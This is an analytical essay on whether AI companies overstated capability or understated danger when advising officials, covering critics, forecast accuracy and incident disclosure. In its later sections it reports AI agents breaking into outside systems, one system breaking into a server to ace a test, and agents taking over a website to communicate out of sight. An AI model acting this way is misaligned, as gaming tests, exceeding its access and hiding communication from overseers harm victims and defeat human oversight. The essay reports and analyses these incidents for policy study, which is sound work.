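Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a less sophisticated listener can reach a good decision if the speakers' interests conflict enough, because one of them will have a reason to reveal what another leaves out. Federal consultations on AI work a little like this. Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses capture regulators through public comments alone, since businesses didn't supply more technical information than other groups. But when only the developer has run tests on an unreleased model, a university can't cite them.

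An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's claim should change an official's estimate. Suppose the official thinks there is a 40% chance that transformative AI is near. The company always says so when it is true, and 80% of the time when it is false. In 1,000 such cases, AI would be near in 400. The company would say it was near in all 400, and also in 480 of the other 600. Only 400 of its 880 claims would be true, so hearing one should raise the official's estimate from 40% to about 45%.

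Now suppose the official thinks there's a 30% chance that the danger is high. The company asks for binding rules 50% of the time if the danger is high, and 5% of the time if it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, it would ask in 150 of the 300 dangerous ones and in 35 of the other 700. A request should raise the official's estimate to about 81% (150 out of 185). If the company doesn't ask, the estimate should fall to about 18% (150 out of 815).

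An official who takes every claim at face value and assumes that a company would always ask for rules if they were needed would do much worse. He would end up certain that AI is near and that the danger is low. The company's messages are the same in both cases, so they mainly mislead officials who don't discount them.

To discount a company's message correctly, an official has to know roughly how often the company speaks up, which depends on why it speaks. In the table, only the company's habits change, and the starting belief stays at 30%.

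| Company's habit | Asks if danger is high | Asks if danger is low | Belief after a request | Belief after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| Wants to burden rivals | 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| Faces officials who dislike rules | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |

If a company wants rules for their effect on rivals, its requests are almost no evidence of danger. If it is only trying not to annoy officials, its requests are as informative as they would otherwise be, but officials can infer almost nothing from its silence. White House officials let companies know in early 2025 that they disliked talk of safety, so they should have taken very little comfort from how few companies asked for rules.

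Even a sceptical official can misjudge how likely a company is to ask for rules. Suppose he thinks the company would ask 90% of the time if the danger were high, when the true figure is 50%. If the company then made no request, he would put the chance of high danger at about 4%, when it should be 18%. The company's past behaviour is the best available guide to the true figure, but a poor one for OpenAI, whose requests changed so much between 2023 and 2026.

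## Can the inflation and deflation critiques both be true?

Both critiques are about accuracy, which the coding rule doesn't measure. OpenAI stressed capability urgency in March 2025, but that wasn't inflation if AGI was close. Likewise, a company that says little about a danger hasn't deflated it if the danger is small. Both critiques can be true of a company only if it claimed more about capability than the evidence supported, and less about danger or the need for rules.

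### Critics of hype

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most careful case for the inflation critique in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades. A better model affects the economy only after companies have built products on it and people have reorganised their work around those products. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

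They think benchmarks mislead people about progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam puts too much weight on knowledge of the law, which suits language models, and too little on the skills lawyers use at work. The same objection applies to Anthropic's October 2024 case for regulation, in which the company inferred a growing weapons risk from scores on coding and science tests.

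Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI acts against its developer's intentions with disastrous results. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go much further. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason or understand the text they produce. They think talk of extinction distracts regulators from wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. Their view had not softened by May 2026, when *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) ridiculed a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders.

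The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is more concerned with how governments react. Its chapter *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI gives officials "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects the people they represent. It adds that warnings about existential risk often have the same effect, because they also portray AI as all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. The institute exaggerates too. It claims that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", but later in the chapter it quotes industry claims of "as little as two years". None of the filings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent the White House in March 2025 gave a date as close as a few months.

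### Critics of secrecy

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. Confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking out, and ordinary whistleblower protections were little help because they focus on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

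The letter makes a narrower charge than the deflation critique. Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that AI companies had admitted to serious risks, and they gave no example of a company withholding evidence from officials. They showed that developers could withhold evidence and had financial reasons to do so. That is a good argument for a reporting law, but it doesn't prove that any developer misled a government.

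Later warnings from employees reached more people. Axios reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 staff at frontier developers signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to advance beyond human control. In September a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months resigned, warning that AI could end humanity. According to Axios, the warning drew 142 million views on X, and many members of Congress responded by calling for new regulation.

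Amodei had been saying similar things for years, so the September episode is poor evidence that Anthropic had hidden the danger. But it suggests that officials can hear a warning many times before they act on it.

### The charge of fear-mongering

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the opposite complaint on 14 October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that suit the company. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

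He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President Vance, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Agreeing with the administration may have been sensible politics, but it doesn't answer a charge of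 fear-mongering, because that depends on whether the danger is real.

Sacks's claim about the states is easier to check and mostly wrong. Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53, but Senator Wiener had already written SB 1047, which Anthropic's suggested changes had weakened. Most of SB 53 applied only to large developers, and Clark had criticised the original RAISE Act partly because he thought it would hurt smaller companies.

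Sacks, Bender and Hanna all think companies talk about catastrophe because it benefits them, but they disagree about the result. Sacks thought this talk led states to pass too many rules, while Bender and Hanna think it led regulators to worry about the wrong harms.

### Four companies that look alike

Suppose that four companies each tell officials that AGI will probably arrive within three years, ask for more power stations, and say that their voluntary safeguards are enough. Under the coding rule, all four show the asymmetry. But the evidence available when they speak is different in each case:

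| Company | Is AGI likely within three years? | Are voluntary safeguards enough? | Inflation critique | Deflation critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | False | False |
| B | Yes | No | False | True |
| C | No | Yes | True | False |
| D | No | No | True | True |

The inflation and deflation critiques are both true only of company D. The scores in the earlier sections therefore can't show which critique is right, even for OpenAI in March 2025.

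A forecast should be judged by the evidence people had when it was made. If a forecaster says rain is certain when the data support a 30% chance, she has exaggerated, even if it rains. So comparing a company's old forecasts with the AI of late 2026 is a useful check, but it can't prove that the company was justified in making those forecasts.

Both critiques also claim that developers shaped what officials believed. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues, with Sanders as its example, that even policymakers who distrust technology companies have "internalized the industry's core narrative of imminent AI transformation". But it links Sanders's views to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the Sanders panel included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Neither man speaks for a developer, so Sanders may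 have got his belief in rapid change partly from people who want to stop the companies.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

| Forecast given to officials | Period it covers | Score in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, July 2023: without safeguards, a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps in a biological attack | Within two to three years | Unscored, no decisive public test |
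| Amodei, August 2024: serious misuse in cyber and biology could come in one to three years | August 2025 to August 2027 | About right on hacking ability, otherwise open |
| OpenAI, March 2025: the American AI sector "approaches" AGI | None | Too vague |
| Anthropic's filing, March 2025: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | To the end of 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic's web summary, March 2025: powerful AI will emerge | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Probably too early |
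| Anthropic's filing, March 2025: dramatic advances, especially in areas such as biological weapons and cyber | Two to four years | About right on cyber, open on biology |
| Amodei, June 2025: AI could change the world fundamentally | To June 2027 | Too vague |

Anthropic's warnings about hacking have held up best. Within about 16 months of its White House filing, both its models and OpenAI's had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport is sceptical of the alarm over these incidents and describes OpenAI's system as trying to ace a cybersecurity test by breaking into the server that held the answers. That may be a fair objection to calling the system "rogue", but the break-in still required the kind of skill Anthropic had predicted.

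The biological forecast from 2023 is much harder to score. To test it, researchers would have to compare how far untrained people got with and without a model's help, and completing that experiment would be dangerous. Amodei also made the forecast conditional on a lack of safeguards, so if no attack has happened, he may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked.

OpenAI's statement about AGI was too vague to score, but it went beyond what most researchers seem to have believed. The same month, a professional society published a survey of nearly 500 researchers, which the AI Now Institute cites. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is only moderately good evidence against OpenAI, because it measured opinion about current approaches, and OpenAI could have expected the sector to find new ones.

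Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most useful one to examine because its filing listed four properties such systems would have. The best evidence for the first, intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, is in mathematics. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased version of Astra was behind major advances on ten open mathematical problems. That result is impressive if true, but it covers only one field, and the filing also named biology and engineering. The multi-day research tasks that OpenAI credits to its agents partly meet the condition about long, independent work. There is weaker evidence that AI can reliably use every digital tool an office worker can, or control laboratory equipment and robots.

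So the forecast in the web summary was probably too early, while the deadline for the one in the filing is still a year away. The filing's other claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", is harder to defend as something anyone knew in March 2025. A month later a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Their median dates for "strong AGI" were then 2028, 2031 and 2031, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. By November they had moved those dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

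A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks something has a 50% chance of happening. Anthropic therefore told the White House that an outcome was certain when some of the best-known believers in fast progress gave it roughly a 50% chance or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply, which is a higher standard than powerful AI. But it is still fairly good evidence of inflation.

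Other experts expected much slower progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that thought the executives' rapid timeline was unlikely. In the institute's June 2026 update, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the panel's forecasts are a poor basis for accusing companies of hype.

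Benchmark scores won't settle the matter either, because neither side has to change its mind when a new model tops a test. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that in 2029 it might still be unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

Forecasts about jobs have fared worse so far. Amodei has warned publicly of an imminent collapse in white-collar work. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They report that even Thompson, who is more worried about AI than they are, sees average economic growth and unemployment below 5%. A collapse could still come, but this gives officials little reason to think that one has begun.

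### What did companies know, and when did they disclose it?

The companies publicly acknowledged the general possibility of catastrophe. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recalls. If they deflated anything, it was the specific evidence from their own systems or the need for rules.

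Anthropic disclosed its findings promptly in at least one case. It published its safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, the month it released the model. Ten days later it told the White House about the report's finding on biological weapons.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a difficult case for the deflation critique. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it first, saying on 16 July that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had told the FBI about the attack without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI staff later revealed that their agents had done it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until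 20 July.

A company can't conceal something it hasn't noticed. But officials would have been wrong to assume that a developer would know when its own agents had attacked someone, and that matters for any rule that relies on companies to report incidents.

Another OpenAI incident supports the critique better. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials knew about this for weeks before it became public in September and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Reuters had also found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without authorisation. Just after that report, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including a duty to report incidents.

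The delay looks worse because OpenAI may already have known about the German website in August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. However, the law's narrow definition of a serious incident might not have covered this case. The Reuters story doesn't establish whether OpenAI had told any government privately. If it had, the secrecy misled the public but not those officials.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents in stages. In July 2026 it announced that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, some of which dated back to April, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic may have held back what it knew, or its staff may have found the cases only when they reviewed old records. An outsider can't tell which without knowing when someone at the company first noticed the break-ins.

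Counting public incidents can make the most open company look like the one whose models misbehave most. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 collection by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's own safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The gap mostly reflects how much each company publishes, rather than a sevenfold difference in how often their models misbehave. METR lists two more incidents that companies shared only anonymously, so an official couldn't ask the developers about them.

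Officials had other sources of warning. In April and June 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at a frontier developer. It concluded that existing methods of monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI could do. An official who had read that conclusion could have asked every developer how it would detect a loss of control.

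Axios reported that in private White House meetings that summer, Altman mainly previewed Astra's capabilities but also discussed building tools that would let the government slow AI development. His message that the technology was powerful and might need to be restrained fits OpenAI's public shift in 2026 better than it fits either critique.

### Which views are consistent?

Severe danger depends on capability. A model that can't reason can't outwit the people supervising it, and one that knows no biology can't help anyone make a pathogen. A critic who thinks companies exaggerate capability will therefore usually deny that they have understated catastrophic danger. Bender and Hanna are the clearest example. On their view, companies can't have understated the danger that chatbots will escape human control, because chatbots are unable to escape it.

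Bender and Hanna can say, without contradicting themselves, that companies understated the harm from wrongful arrests and discrimination. But departing employees make a different charge, and evidence that companies understated these harms does not support it.

Other combinations are consistent, and the best supported is that companies exaggerated how soon AGI would arrive and also understated the need for rules. In the Asterisk essay, the *AI 2027* forecasters join Narayanan and Kapoor in supporting mandatory disclosure of developers' safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. The two groups disagree by decades about when AI will transform society, so the case for these measures doesn't depend on AGI being close. By that standard, OpenAI asked the White House for too little in March 2025, even if AGI was far off.

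The agreement does not extend to licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor reject rules that restrict who can build or release powerful models, because they think such rules would concentrate power in a few companies and fail badly once someone got around them. In their view, Altman asked for too much regulation in 2023, but OpenAI asked for too little in 2025. A critic who says that companies "understated the need for rules" should therefore specify which rules were needed.

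Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. This combination is also consistent, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for offices to reorganise around a new tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply to him. But they argue that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so blocking a release would delay attackers by a few months at most. They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

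Their argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short delay. They themselves say that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and a few months could help a hospital with hundreds of security holes to fix. The FRONTIER Act's temporary suspension power would be easier to defend on these grounds than a licensing system.

A company can also exaggerate a model's ability and still understate its danger, if it exaggerates the safeguards even more. Suppose a model could help with 20% of the steps in an attack, and its safeguards block half the requests for that help. An attacker would get help with 10% of the steps. If the company tells officials that the model could help with 30% of the steps but that the safeguards block 90% of requests, the officials will expect the attacker to get help with only 3%.

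OpenAI may have overstated its safeguards in its 2023 assurance to Brussels about ChatGPT's refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of AI hype, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that training models to refuse misuse has proved "extremely brittle". The model often lacks the information to distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one. So people who doubt the industry's forecasts can have their own reasons to doubt its assurances about safety.

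Both critiques also apply to the language used to describe the 2026 incidents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that phrases such as "going rogue" and "escape" suit AI companies, because people who believe that agents act autonomously will pay less attention to human responsibility. On this view, the words make the technology sound more impressive and the company less to blame. But a developer can fail to supervise a system that really can act on its own, so someone can reject the word "rogue" and still think the incidents were alarming.

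| View of capability | View of danger or rules | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies named dates that were too early | They understated the need for disclosure rules | Yes |
| Companies exaggerated the speed of economic change | They understated the danger of misuse | Yes |
| Companies exaggerated what a model could do | They understated its danger by overstating the safeguards | Yes |
| Chatbots cannot reason at all | Companies understated the danger that chatbots will outwit people | No |
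| Anthropic's capability claims were accurate | Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as Sacks said | Yes, if safeguards or defences are good |

The two camps still disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters expect it to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that today's arguments about AI's limits won't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow work of testing AI in the real world would still hold it back, though they admit their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. If self-improvement does begin soon, Anthropic's dates will look much less inflated, and the voluntary partnership OpenAI offered in 2025 will look even less adequate.
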